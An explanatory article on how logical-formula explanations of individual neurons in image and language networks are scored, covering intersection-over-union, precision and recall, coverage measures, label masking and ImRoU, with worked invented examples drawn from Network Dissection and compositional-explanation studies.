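# Scoring logical-formula explanations of neurons: intersection-over-union, activation thresholds and activation ranges

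## What is scored when a logical formula is offered as an explanation of a neuron?

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts them until the network can do some task, such as naming the kind of scene in a photograph. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to, so what each one responds to has to be discovered after training. One method is to attach a short logical formula over human concepts to a unit and measure how well the formula fits. For example, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) attached "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" to unit 483 of an image classifier. The score measures how close the formula comes to being true in the parts of images where the unit is active and false everywhere else.

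A neuron, or unit, is one scalar output of a layer, and its value for a given input is called its activation. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Each filter counts as one neuron (a "channel") and returns a grid of numbers, one per image position, so the same neuron can be strongly active in one part of a photograph and inactive in another. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a neuron in a language model as a unit in a transformer's MLP block, a stage that processes each position of the text separately. Such a neuron also outputs one number per position.

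A logical formula is what Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call an input-based explanation. It approximates the function from an input to the neuron's activation and does not describe how the activation affects the network's output.

### From single concepts to formulas

This kind of scoring was first used for single-word labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an automatic substitute for the usual practice, in which a person looks at the images that activate a neuron most and guesses their common theme. The method treats each neuron as a crude segmentation program that marks the pixels belonging to some object, and labels the neuron with the concept whose pixels it marks best.

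They also had to show that it makes sense to label single neurons. They randomly rotated the representation formed by the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a suitably adjusted network would classify exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one neuron fell by 80%. So individual neurons line up with human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do, at least in that layer. The labels varied in quality. On neurons that people found interpretable, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of human-written descriptions.

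A single word often fits a neuron poorly. In the classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, Network Dissection gives unit 106 the label "bullring". Their longer formula for the same unit includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other concepts but excludes football fields, which suggests that the unit responds to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's scoring but expanded the candidates from single concepts to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which they called compositional explanations. Other researchers have changed the score or given up the fixed vocabulary. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares several such methods. One of them, INVERT, also composes concepts logically but ranks candidates by how well the neuron separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, so it needs no pixel-level annotation.

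### The probing dataset and its concept masks

Testing a formula requires inputs for which we already know whether it is true. These inputs make up the probing dataset, a collection of images in which annotators have marked where each concept appears. The network was usually trained on different data.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues built their dataset, Broden, by merging five existing image collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, which include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each concept and each image there is a concept mask, a map with a 1 at every pixel that carries the concept and a 0 at every other pixel. Masks can overlap. In their example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg belongs to the masks for "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, and a program assigns every pixel one of eleven colour names.

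Annotation at this level of detail is expensive, so *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model instead. The user supplies any list of concepts, and the model labels each pixel with the most likely one. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

The connectives act on these masks pixel by pixel. OR takes every pixel in either mask, AND takes only the pixels in both, and NOT swaps the ones and zeros, so "AND NOT blue" removes the blue pixels from the mask built by the preceding part of the formula. A formula therefore describes individual pixels rather than whole images. "Cat AND dog" is false at every pixel of a photograph that shows a cat next to a dog, since no pixel belongs to both animals. AND is useful mainly when it joins labels of different kinds. One formula that Mu and Andreas found for several neurons is "pillow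 OR (bed AND bedroom)". Here "bedroom" is a scene label that covers the entire image, so the part in parentheses selects the pixels of beds in bedrooms.

### From activations to a mask

The neuron's side of the comparison takes three steps. First, the researcher runs every image in the probing dataset through the network, without training it, and records the neuron's activations.

The grid of activations is much coarser than the image because convolutional networks reduce the image's resolution as they process it. The second step therefore enlarges the grid to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between known points with weighted averages of their neighbours. Each pixel now has an activation, but any detail finer than the original grid comes from the interpolation, not the network.

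The third step is binarization. Activations are continuous and concept masks are binary, so the procedure needs a cutoff above which the neuron counts as active. Network Dissection gives each neuron its own cutoff T, chosen so that only the highest 0.5% of its activations over all positions in the dataset exceed it, or P(activation > T) = 0.005. Mu and Andreas do the same for images. This percentage is a convention, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the highest 1% instead. The pixels above the cutoff form the activation mask, so a different cutoff changes the mask and may change which formula scores highest.

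### Ten pixels by hand

Suppose an image has ten pixels and the neuron's cutoff is 2.0. The numbers below are invented, and the formula is the one for unit 483.

| Pixel | What is there | water | river | water OR river | blue | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | Activation | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | green tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
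| 3 | green tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | blue water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | blue water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 6 | green water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 7 | green water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 8 | brown river | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 9 | brown river | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 10 | green tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1 |

"Water OR river" holds at pixels 4 to 9. Pixels 4 and 5 are blue, so "AND NOT blue" removes them and the formula's mask is 6, 7, 8 and 9. The activation mask is 7, 8, 9 and 10. The two masks agree on most of their pixels but not on all: the formula is true at pixel 6, where the activation stays just under the cutoff, and the neuron is active at pixel 10, which is a tree. (Interpolation from a coarse grid can easily produce errors like the second one, where activation spills over a river bank.)

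Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the number of locations in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Here three pixels are in both (7, 8 and 9) and five are in at least one (6 to 10), so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. An IoU of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they share no locations. Pixels 1 to 5, where the formula is false and the neuron is inactive, do not affect the IoU.

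No formula over these labels could do better, however long, because the annotations themselves limit the score. Pixels 6 and 7 have the same labels, so every formula is either true at both or false at both. The same goes for the three trees.

The procedure counts the pixels that are in both masks across all images in the dataset and divides by the number that are in at least one mask, rather than averaging a separate ratio for each image. An image full of rivers therefore affects the score more than one with a small stream in the corner. Bau and colleagues also correct for incomplete annotation. When they score a concept, they use only images with at least one label of the same category, because an image that nobody annotated for textures should not count against a texture.

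### Building the candidates and keeping the best

Network Dissection considers only single concepts, so it can try them all. It counts the neuron as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04, a much lower value than the 0.6 in the invented example. The paper reports that changing this cutoff changes how many neurons pass in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

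There are too many possible formulas to search exhaustively. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give an expression for the number of candidates when no concept repeats and the formula grows from left to right, one concept at a time. For 1,105 concepts and the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, the count is about 12 billion formulas of at most three concepts. An exhaustive search would have to compare each one with the neuron at every pixel of every image.

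Mu and Andreas use beam search instead. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU (the "beam"). It then extends each of the ten with every concept in the vocabulary through every connective, scores the new formulas, and keeps the best ten of those. It repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length. With three connectives, each round requires about 33,000 comparisons.

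The small image shows why the search keeps ten candidates instead of one. "River" alone has an IoU of 0.5 there. "Water OR river" scores 3/7, about 0.43, because it includes the blue water, but adding "AND NOT blue" raises the score to 0.6. A search that kept only the best formula from each round would discard "water OR river" before "AND NOT blue" could be added. A beam of ten makes such losses rarer but does not guarantee that the best formula survives.

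For the image experiments, Mu and Andreas used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They examined all 512 units of its final convolutional layer. They probed these units with ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes, using 1,105 concepts from four of Broden's categories (scenes, objects, parts and colours). For most of the analysis, they limited formulas to a length of ten.

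They then read the length-ten formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and sorted them by hand. About 31% of the neurons were polysemantic, meaning they were active for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 others, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as kinds of tower or things in bathrooms. Another 28 seemed to share a visual theme not named in the formula. The remaining 10 had formulas like the one for water, in which part of a concept is excluded. Two authors judged which concepts belong together, without using a score.

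### What kind of claim the winning formula makes

The output is a formula and a number. The number measures how much the pixels where the neuron is active overlap with the pixels where the formula is true, for a given dataset and activation cutoff. La Rosa and Gilpin call this spatial alignment, which seems the right phrase because it implies nothing beyond overlap in location.

A formula can only contain annotated concepts, so when the right concept is missing, the search assembles the nearest match from the concepts it has. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They think the neuron detects vertical rails, which all three objects have, but Broden has no label for those. Someone who read the formula literally would misunderstand the neuron, even though the formula does overlap with its activations.

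It also depends on what occurs together in the images. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, give the example of a neuron active on pictures of planes. If the planes in the dataset are nearly always in the sky, we cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the neuron responds to planes or to planes against the sky. La Rosa et al. think concept labels reduce this problem compared with looking at whole images, but do not claim that labels remove it.

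Overlap between a formula and a neuron's activations does not show that the network uses the neuron for anything. Mu and Andreas warn against taking their explanations as "causal proof" that a model encodes a concept. Testing for a causal role requires an intervention, such as the one Bau and colleagues made on a different scene classifier in the 2020 study. When they forced the four neurons that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts to output zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Network Dissection had used IoU scores to match those neurons with snow, mountains, houses and trees, but the intervention was needed to show that they affected the classification.

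## How does intersection-over-union rank formulas, and what do precision, recall and coverage add?

Scoring a formula starts by sorting every location into one of four groups, according to whether the formula is true there and whether the neuron is active. In the ten-pixel image, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" gives these counts:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Formula true | 3 (pixels 7, 8, 9) | 1 (pixel 6) |
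| Formula false | 1 (pixel 10) | 5 (pixels 1 to 5) |

The three pixels in the top left cell are hits. Pixel 6 is a false alarm, since the formula is true there but the neuron is inactive, and pixel 10 is a miss, where the neuron is active but the formula is false. Three scores follow from these counts:

Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall = hits / (hits + misses)

IoU = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

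Precision and recall measure how well the formula predicts where the neuron is active. Precision is the chance that the neuron is active at a random pixel where the formula is true, and recall is the chance that the formula is true at a random pixel where the neuron is active. In this example both are 3/4, and the IoU is 3/5 as before.

None of the three scores uses the bottom right cell, since counting it would reward formulas that describe nothing. With the usual cutoff, a neuron is inactive at 99.5% of pixels, and a formula that is false everywhere would agree with the neuron at all of them.

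### How IoU combines precision and recall

We can write IoU in terms of the other two scores by turning the fractions upside down:

1/precision = (hits + false alarms) / hits

1/recall = (hits + misses) / hits

The sum of the two right-hand sides counts the hits twice. Subtracting 1 removes the extra copy and leaves (hits + false alarms + misses) / hits, which is 1/IoU. Therefore:

IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

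IoU is therefore never higher than the lower of precision and recall. A formula with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.09 has an IoU just under 0.09, and raising its precision to 1 without changing its recall would only bring the IoU to 0.09.

The expression is also symmetric in precision and recall, so we cannot tell from IoU alone which kind of error a formula makes. Mu and Andreas report a mean IoU of 0.059 for the best single concepts in their image classifier. If precision and recall are equal, both are about 0.11 at that IoU. But a formula with perfect precision and a recall of 0.059 has the same IoU, and so does one with perfect recall and a precision of 0.059. The first would reliably describe a small part of the neuron's activity, and the second would very loosely describe all of it.

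Some papers report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts, F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Dividing the top and bottom by (hits + false alarms + misses) gives:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so for a given activation mask the formula with the highest IoU also has the highest F1, even though the scores themselves differ (for the ten pixels, F1 is 0.75 and IoU is 0.6). In their survey of evaluation methods, Oikarinen and colleagues list F1 for two studies of language models and IoU for several studies of image networks, but this difference in scoring would never change which explanation of a neuron ranks highest.

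Scoring with F1 instead of IoU can change which method looks better on average. Suppose one method finds formulas with IoUs of 0.1 and 0.5 for two neurons, and another finds formulas with an IoU of 0.28 for both. The first method has the higher mean IoU (0.30 against 0.28), but the second has the higher mean F1 (0.44 against 0.42), because a given increase in IoU raises F1 more when IoU is low.

### Three formulas for one neuron

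The best formula can depend heavily on which score we use. In this invented example, a neuron is active at 500 pixels of a probing dataset, and we compare three one-word formulas. "Harbour" is a scene label that covers whole photographs, and "sail" is a part of a boat.

| Formula | Pixels where true | Hits | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: boat | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.154 | 0.267 |
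| B: harbour | 5,000 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.078 | 0.145 |
| C: sail | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.089 | 0.164 |

"Boat" has the highest IoU, "harbour" the highest recall and "sail" the highest precision. Each label alone would give a user a different idea of the neuron.

The label "harbour" describes where most of the neuron's activity comes from, since the photograph shows a harbour at four out of five pixels where the neuron is active. But the label is nearly useless for predicting where the neuron will be active, because the neuron is inactive at 92% of harbour pixels and the label gives no way to identify the other 8%.

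"Sail" is good for that kind of prediction, because the neuron is active nine times out of ten where there is a sail. But sails account for only 45 of the 500 active pixels, and the user doesn't learn this from the label. The label would probably mislead a user who wanted to know whether the neuron ever matters in photographs without sails.

"Boat" is a poor compromise. The neuron is inactive at 280 of the 400 boat pixels, and 380 of the 500 active pixels show something other than a boat. "Boat" still scores highest because it does passably on both counts and its mask is close in size to the neuron's. The IoU of two masks cannot exceed the size of the smaller one divided by the size of the larger one. That limit is 0.1 for both "harbour" (500/5,000) and "sail" (50/500), so neither could have beaten "boat" even with the greatest possible overlap. IoU therefore favours formulas that are true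 at about as many pixels as the neuron is active at, and the researcher sets that number by choosing the cutoff.

Plain accuracy would do worse than any of these scores because it would rank a formula that is false everywhere above "boat". If 500 pixels are the top 0.5%, the dataset has 100,000 pixels. "Boat" is wrong at 660 of them and the always-false formula at only 500, so their accuracies are 99.34% and 99.50%.

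A smaller example from Oikarinen and colleagues has a known right answer. The probing set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" scores 1 on every measure. "Animal" also has a recall of 1, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" and "cat" both have a precision of 1, since the neuron is active on every dog and cat. Only IoU ranks "pet" alone at the top; "dog" scores 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

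If we have to choose a formula by a single score, IoU is safer than precision or recall. Those two are more useful afterwards, for finding out what is wrong with the chosen formula.

### Papers use the names both ways round

In the definitions above, the formula is the prediction and the neuron's activity is the truth. Many papers reverse these roles. Bau and colleagues describe IoU as a unit's accuracy in detecting a concept, which makes the neuron's activity the prediction and the annotated mask the truth. Reversing the roles swaps false alarms with misses, and precision with recall. IoU and F1 stay the same because they weight both kinds of error equally.

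Precision and recall swap depending on whether the label predicts the neuron or the neuron predicts the label, and this has caused confusion. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed paid workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit. The workers named the common theme and marked the segments that did not fit it. Zhou and colleagues called the share of fitting segments the unit's precision, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. But this is a share of the cases where the neuron is active, so it is recall if the label is supposed to predict the neuron, and Oikarinen and colleagues classify it that way. Apart from three strongly negative images, included to check that the workers were careful, the workers saw only segments where the unit was highly active. The score therefore does not measure false alarms,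 where the label applies but the neuron is inactive, and a worker who called the pets neuron an animal detector would have given it a perfect score.

The same two ratios also have other names. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) introduced the term "detection accuracy" for how consistently a neuron detects its explanation, and La Rosa and colleagues later added "activation coverage".

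| Ratio | If the formula predicts the neuron | If the neuron detects the concept | Name in the 2023 clustered paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| hits / pixels where the formula is true | precision | recall | detection accuracy |
| hits / pixels where the neuron is active | recall | precision | activation coverage |

The only safe way to read a reported "precision of 0.9" is to look up what the paper divides by.

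### Counting pixels and counting images

Because all the ratios so far pool pixels over the whole dataset, a few large regions can outweigh many small ones. For example, a neuron might mark distant boats almost perfectly. In each of nine photographs with a small boat, its activation mask and the boat's mask together cover 20 pixels and share 18 of them. In a tenth photograph, where a hull fills the frame, the two masks together cover 1,000 pixels and share only 30. The pooled IoU is (9 × 18 + 30) / (9 × 20 + 1,000) = 192/1,180, or 0.16, while the average of the ten separate IoUs is 0.81.

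Pooling avoids the undefined scores that can arise when IoU is computed for each image separately. A neuron with a high cutoff is inactive in most images, and if the label's mask is also empty in one of them, that image's IoU is 0/0. But the example shows that one close-up can outweigh nine images in which the label fits.

La Rosa and colleagues therefore define two measures that count images. For both, an image counts as a success if the activation mask and the formula's mask share at least one pixel. They define the measures for any activation range, and a range with no upper limit gives the usual activation mask.

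Sample coverage = successful images / images where the formula is true at some pixel

Explanation coverage = successful images / images where the neuron is active at some pixel

Sample coverage is the image-level counterpart of precision, and explanation coverage is the image-level counterpart of recall. If a formula is true somewhere in 40 images, the neuron is active somewhere in 100, and the two masks overlap in 30, then sample coverage is 30/40 = 0.75 and explanation coverage is 30/100 = 0.3. In the boat example, sample coverage is 1 because the masks share some pixels in all ten photographs.

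The paper defines explanation coverage differently in its prose and its equation. The prose describes it as the percentage of dataset samples that the explanation covers, which would put every image in the denominator. The equation divides only by the images where the neuron is active in the chosen range, which makes more sense. If a neuron is active in 200 of 20,000 images and the formula overlaps with its activity in all 200, the equation gives 1, while the prose version would give 0.01 and would mainly measure how rarely the neuron is active. The paper also interprets a value near one as meaning that the neuron is active when the input contains the concept, but that describes sample coverage.

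La Rosa and colleagues computed these measures for the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with ADE20K as the probing dataset. The following averages are for the usual cutoff at the top 0.5%:

| Measure | Best single concept | Best formula of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Precision (detection accuracy) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Recall (activation coverage) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sample coverage | 0.58 | 0.53 |
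| Explanation coverage | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Label masking | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The gap between precision and sample coverage is the most informative part of the table. On average, the neuron is active somewhere on the concept in more than half of the images that contain it, but at only 15% of the concept's pixels. This pattern would appear if a neuron responded to wheels and the label were "car". It would also appear with scene labels, which La Rosa and colleagues report make up most of the single-concept labels. Any activity in a photograph of a bedroom overlaps with "bedroom", and one overlapping pixel is enough for the image to count towards sample coverage. High sample coverage is therefore much weaker evidence for a scene label than for a small object.

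Recall and explanation coverage are both low, at about 0.14. Even the highest-scoring label does not match most of the pixels, or most of the images, in which the neuron is highly active. The standard deviations are large (0.20 for the explanation coverage of single concepts), so some neurons score considerably higher.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend reading all the measures together because each has a weakness. I agree, at least for this table, which would look quite different if any one row were removed.

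### Label masking

Label masking, in the last row of that table, changes the input and runs the network again, whereas the other measures compare two existing masks.

For each image in which the neuron is active, the procedure makes a copy that hides everything except the parts where the formula is true. It feeds both versions to the network and compares the neuron's activations at the pixels that were active in the original. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The score is the average similarity over all images where the neuron was active in the chosen range. La Rosa and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of a strong connection between the formula and the activation range.

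If a neuron is active because of a sail, it should stay active when only the sail is visible. If its activity disappears, the neuron probably depended on the sea or the sky around the sail, which comparing masks would not have revealed.

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether activity disappears, though, because it ignores overall size. Suppose the neuron has activations of 4, 5 and 6 at three active pixels. If hiding the rest of the image halves them, the cosine similarity is still 1. If all three drop to 0.1, the similarity is 0.99, although the activity has almost vanished. The similarity falls much only when the pattern changes, as with activations of 2, 0 and 0, which give 0.46. Since all the original activations lie above the cutoff, they will often be similar in size, so almost any even, positive response to the masked image counts as a close match.

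This seems to matter in practice, judging by the averages in the table. The neuron's activity overlaps with the best single concept in only 14% of the images in which the neuron is active. Each image contributes at most 1 to the average, so if the other images contributed nothing, label masking could be at most 0.14. The reported value is 0.62. If the published numbers were computed with the equation, most of the score comes from images in which the formula and the activity share no pixels.

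La Rosa and colleagues also give a version without the normalization, the difference between the activations in the masked and the original images. A low value indicates a strong connection. This version would register the drop from 5 to 0.1, but it depends on how large a neuron's activations are, so it is hard to compare between neurons. In their preliminary experiments, it varied a great deal and gave similar averages for the different methods.

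### Detection accuracy as a second judge

Makinwa and colleagues objected that researchers cite a formula's IoU as evidence that it is a good explanation, even though the search chose the formula for its IoU. Judging formulas by IoU also nearly always favors longer ones. For unit 106, the sports-ground neuron, IoU rises from 0.049 for "bullring" to 0.169 for the ten-concept formula. Makinwa and colleagues wanted a measure that did not reward length.

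They compared the best single concept with the best formula of length three for every unit in the final layers of four image classifiers. This table gives the percentage of units for which the longer formula scored higher:

| Network | Units | By IoU | By detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% |
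| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% |

In three of the four networks, detection accuracy was higher for the single concept than for the longer formula in more than half of the units.

It is not entirely clear what the 2021 experiments measured. According to the paper's text, the score is the fraction of images containing the explanation in which the neuron's activity overlaps with it, regardless of how much of the concept the neuron covers. La Rosa and colleagues called this quantity sample coverage in 2023, while the 2023 equation for detection accuracy counts pixels. The two measures give very different results. For single concepts in ResNet-18, sample coverage averages 0.58 and the pixel version 0.15. When formulas grow to length three, sample coverage falls to 0.53 while the pixel version rises to 0.18, which is consistent with the earlier experiments having counted images. This is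 only a hint, since an average can rise even if the score falls for most units.

Whichever version they used, a high detection accuracy doesn't show that a formula accounts for much of the neuron's activity. "Sail" would score higher than "boat" on this measure despite a recall of 0.09. A longer formula that scores lower may still be the better description, because its extra concepts may have raised recall more than they lowered precision.

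Makinwa and colleagues gave another argument for their score, detection accuracy. For each unit, they measured how often the classifier was right on images where the unit was active or its explanation was present, and on images where both were true. Across units, the classifier's accuracy correlated more strongly with detection accuracy than with IoU. For formulas of length three, the correlations were 0.33 for detection accuracy and 0.27 for IoU on the first set of images, and 0.49 and 0.12 on the second.

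This is weaker support than it may seem, because a faithful explanation need not belong to a useful neuron. Mu and Andreas found that higher IoU correlated with better predictions in their image classifier (0.31) and with worse predictions in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another (−0.60). In the sentence model, the neurons that formulas described well mostly responded to crude cues such as single words. A score that tracked that model's accuracy would have ranked the better explanations lower.

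Detection accuracy was also a bad target for the search. Makinwa and colleagues let IoU fill the beam as before but chose the formula in it with the highest detection accuracy. With this change, 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 were explained by a single concept, and the correlations with the classifier's accuracy fell. We can see why from the definition of precision. If two concepts do not overlap, the precision of "X OR Y" is the average of their separate precisions, weighted by size. When a neuron is active on 90% of sail pixels and 30% of flag pixels, the precision of "sail OR flag" is between 30% and 90%. Joining two such concepts with OR therefore never gives a higher precision than the better one has alone, however much more of the neuron's activity the longer formula would explain.

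Makinwa and colleagues had more success with detection accuracy as a stopping rule. The search still ranks formulas by IoU, but it stops extending a formula once detection accuracy no longer improves, so nobody has to set a maximum length in advance. Under this rule, 245 of the 512 units received a single concept and the rest received formulas of various lengths. They read through the 245 and judged that in 179 cases the single word captured the common theme of the longer formula from the ordinary search. In the other 66, the search stopped only because the longer formulas did not raise detection accuracy. The correlations with the classifier's accuracy were slightly higher than for formulas of fixed length (0.34 and 0.53). They acknowledge that keeping the shorter formula whenever the next step brings no improvement is a weakness, and suggest allowing some tolerance in future work.

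### Whole-scene concepts and ImRoU

Detection accuracy does not solve the problem with scene labels. "Harbour" covers every pixel of every harbour photograph, so it cannot show which part of the photograph activates the neuron. It can still reach a competitive IoU if the neuron is active over a good part of a few harbour photographs, because every active pixel in them counts as a hit, wherever it is in the image.

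La Rosa and colleagues describe a modified score, ImRoU, which they credit to Harth and which discourages such labels. In each image, it works out how many hits we should expect if the formula's pixels were scattered over the image at random. If the neuron is active at m of the image's n pixels and the formula is true at s of them, that number is m × s / n. The score subtracts a fraction r of this random overlap from the actual overlap before dividing by the union:

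ImRoU = (overlap − r × m × s / n) / union, with the counts added up over images

Suppose a neuron is active at 40 of an image's 100 pixels. The scene label "harbour" is true at all 100, so it has 40 hits and an IoU of 0.40. The object label "boat" is true at 20 pixels, 16 of which are hits, so its IoU is 16/44, or 0.36. IoU therefore ranks "harbour" higher. But the overlap expected by chance is 40 × 100 / 100 = 40 for "harbour", the same as its actual overlap, and only 8 for "boat". Subtracting r = 0.75 times the expected overlap from the hits lowers the score for "harbour" to (40 − 30) / 100 = 0.10 and the score for "boat" to (16 − 6) / 44 = 0.23, so "boat" now ranks higher.

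The value of r sets how strong the penalty is. At r = 0 the score is ordinary IoU. At r = 1, any label that fills its images scores exactly 0 for every neuron, because its actual overlap always equals its random overlap.

A score of 0 seems too severe. If a neuron is active only in photographs of harbours, "harbour" is true and informative, even though it does not locate the activity within them. ImRoU computes the random overlap separately within each image, so it gives no credit for picking out the right images. Setting r below 1 keeps some of that credit. A comparison with chance over the whole dataset would also give credit for this, but it is a different calculation. How much a scene label should count depends on whether the user wants to know where in an image the neuron is active or in which images. According to La Rosa and colleagues, Harth similarly claims only that a high percentage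 of scene concepts is undesirable in some circumstances.

The penalty applies to the mask of the whole formula, not to the individual concepts in it. "Bed AND bedroom" contains a scene label, but its mask covers only beds, so its random overlap is small and it keeps most of its score under ImRoU.

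## Why do longer formulas score higher, and does the search find the best one?

In the invented example with boats, harbours and sails, "boat" had the highest IoU of the three labels, with 120 hits and a union of 780 pixels (120/780 = 0.154). Adding a second concept can raise this score even if that concept alone fits the neuron worse than "boat" does.

### When an added concept raises the score

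Suppose the dataset also has 100 pixels of piers, none of them on a boat, and the neuron is active at 20 of them. "Boat OR pier" has 140 hits. The union grows by only 80 pixels, because it already included the 20 where the neuron is active. The IoU rises to 140/860, or 0.163, although the neuron is inactive at 80% of the pixels that "pier" adds.

For the general case, call the current number of hits H and the size of the union U, and let "OR D" add h hits and f false alarms. The IoU changes from H/U to (H + h)/(U + f), which is an increase exactly when:

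h / f > H / U

Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU only if the ratio of new hits to new false alarms exceeds the current IoU. For the piers this ratio is 20/80 = 0.25, which is above 0.154. Only pixels outside the existing mask count. If every sail belongs to a boat, "boat OR sail" has the same mask as "boat", so the IoU doesn't change, however well "sail" fits the neuron.

We can also write the condition as a minimum for the share of new pixels at which the neuron is active. That minimum is IoU / (1 + IoU):

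| Current IoU | The neuron must be active at more than this share of the new pixels |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% |
| 0.154 | 13.3% |
| 0.30 | 23.1% |
| 0.60 | 37.5% |

This minimum is always below the formula's own precision, so an added concept can lower precision and still raise IoU. For example, adding "pier" lowers precision from 0.30 to 0.28 but raises recall from 0.24 to 0.28.

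Real formulas have low scores, near the top of the table, where even a weak addition can raise the score. In their open-vocabulary paper, La Rosa and Gilpin report a mean IoU of 0.070 and a mean precision of 0.137 for formulas of up to three concepts, using human annotations and the highest activation range. At an IoU of 0.070, adding another concept raises the score if the neuron is active at more than 6.5% of the pixels the concept adds, which is less than half the mean precision.

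That is still far more than an unrelated concept would usually reach. With the usual cutoff, a neuron is active at 0.5% of all pixels, so a minimum of 5% is ten times the average rate. Concepts that cover very few pixels are the exception, because one accidental match can be enough to reach the minimum.

The condition for "AND NOT D" is the mirror image. If it removes r hits and f false alarms, the IoU becomes (H − r)/(U − f). The removed hits stay in the union because the neuron is still active there. The IoU rises when:

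r / f < H / U

Suppose adding "AND NOT white" to "boat OR pier" removes 10 hits and 100 false alarms. The ratio of removed hits to removed false alarms is 0.1, below the current IoU of 0.163, so the IoU rises to 130/760, or 0.171. The neuron is active at 9% of the removed pixels, 18 times its average rate, but a reader might take the new formula to mean that the neuron is rarely active on white boats and piers. An exclusion that raises the score only means that the ratio of hits to false alarms among the removed pixels was lower than the formula's IoU.

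### What happened when formulas grew to ten concepts

In the image classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, the mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Beyond ten concepts, they saw diminishing returns. A search that allows ten concepts also keeps the best shorter formulas it has found, so its top score cannot fall, and only the size of the increase is informative.

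Unit 106, the sports-ground neuron, gained more than most units. Its IoU rises from 0.05 for "bullring" to 0.12 for "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and 0.17 for the ten-concept formula, so the first two added concepts account for more than half of the gain.

Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The exclusion doesn't fully support this, because it can raise the score even if the neuron is active on football fields far more often than average. At an IoU of about 0.16, adding "AND NOT football field" raises the score as long as the neuron is active at fewer than 14% of the removed pixels, and 14% is almost 28 times its average rate.

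Their appendix lists the first 40 units of the layer, without selection, and the gains vary a great deal. These four show the range:

| Unit | Theme, as the authors describe it | Length 1 | Length 3 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | fields of plants | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 16 | unrelated: gyms, windmills, other | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 24 | unrelated: beds, fireplaces, other | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
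| 30 | porches | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

### Does the extra length describe the neuron?

The best evidence that longer formulas describe something real is that their words are often related in meaning, even though IoU does not depend on meaning. The search added pitches and courts to "bullring". If these additions were accidents of the scoring, they could just as easily have been wardrobes and bridges. For unit 7, whose best single label is "vineyard", the search added "orchard" and "corn field".

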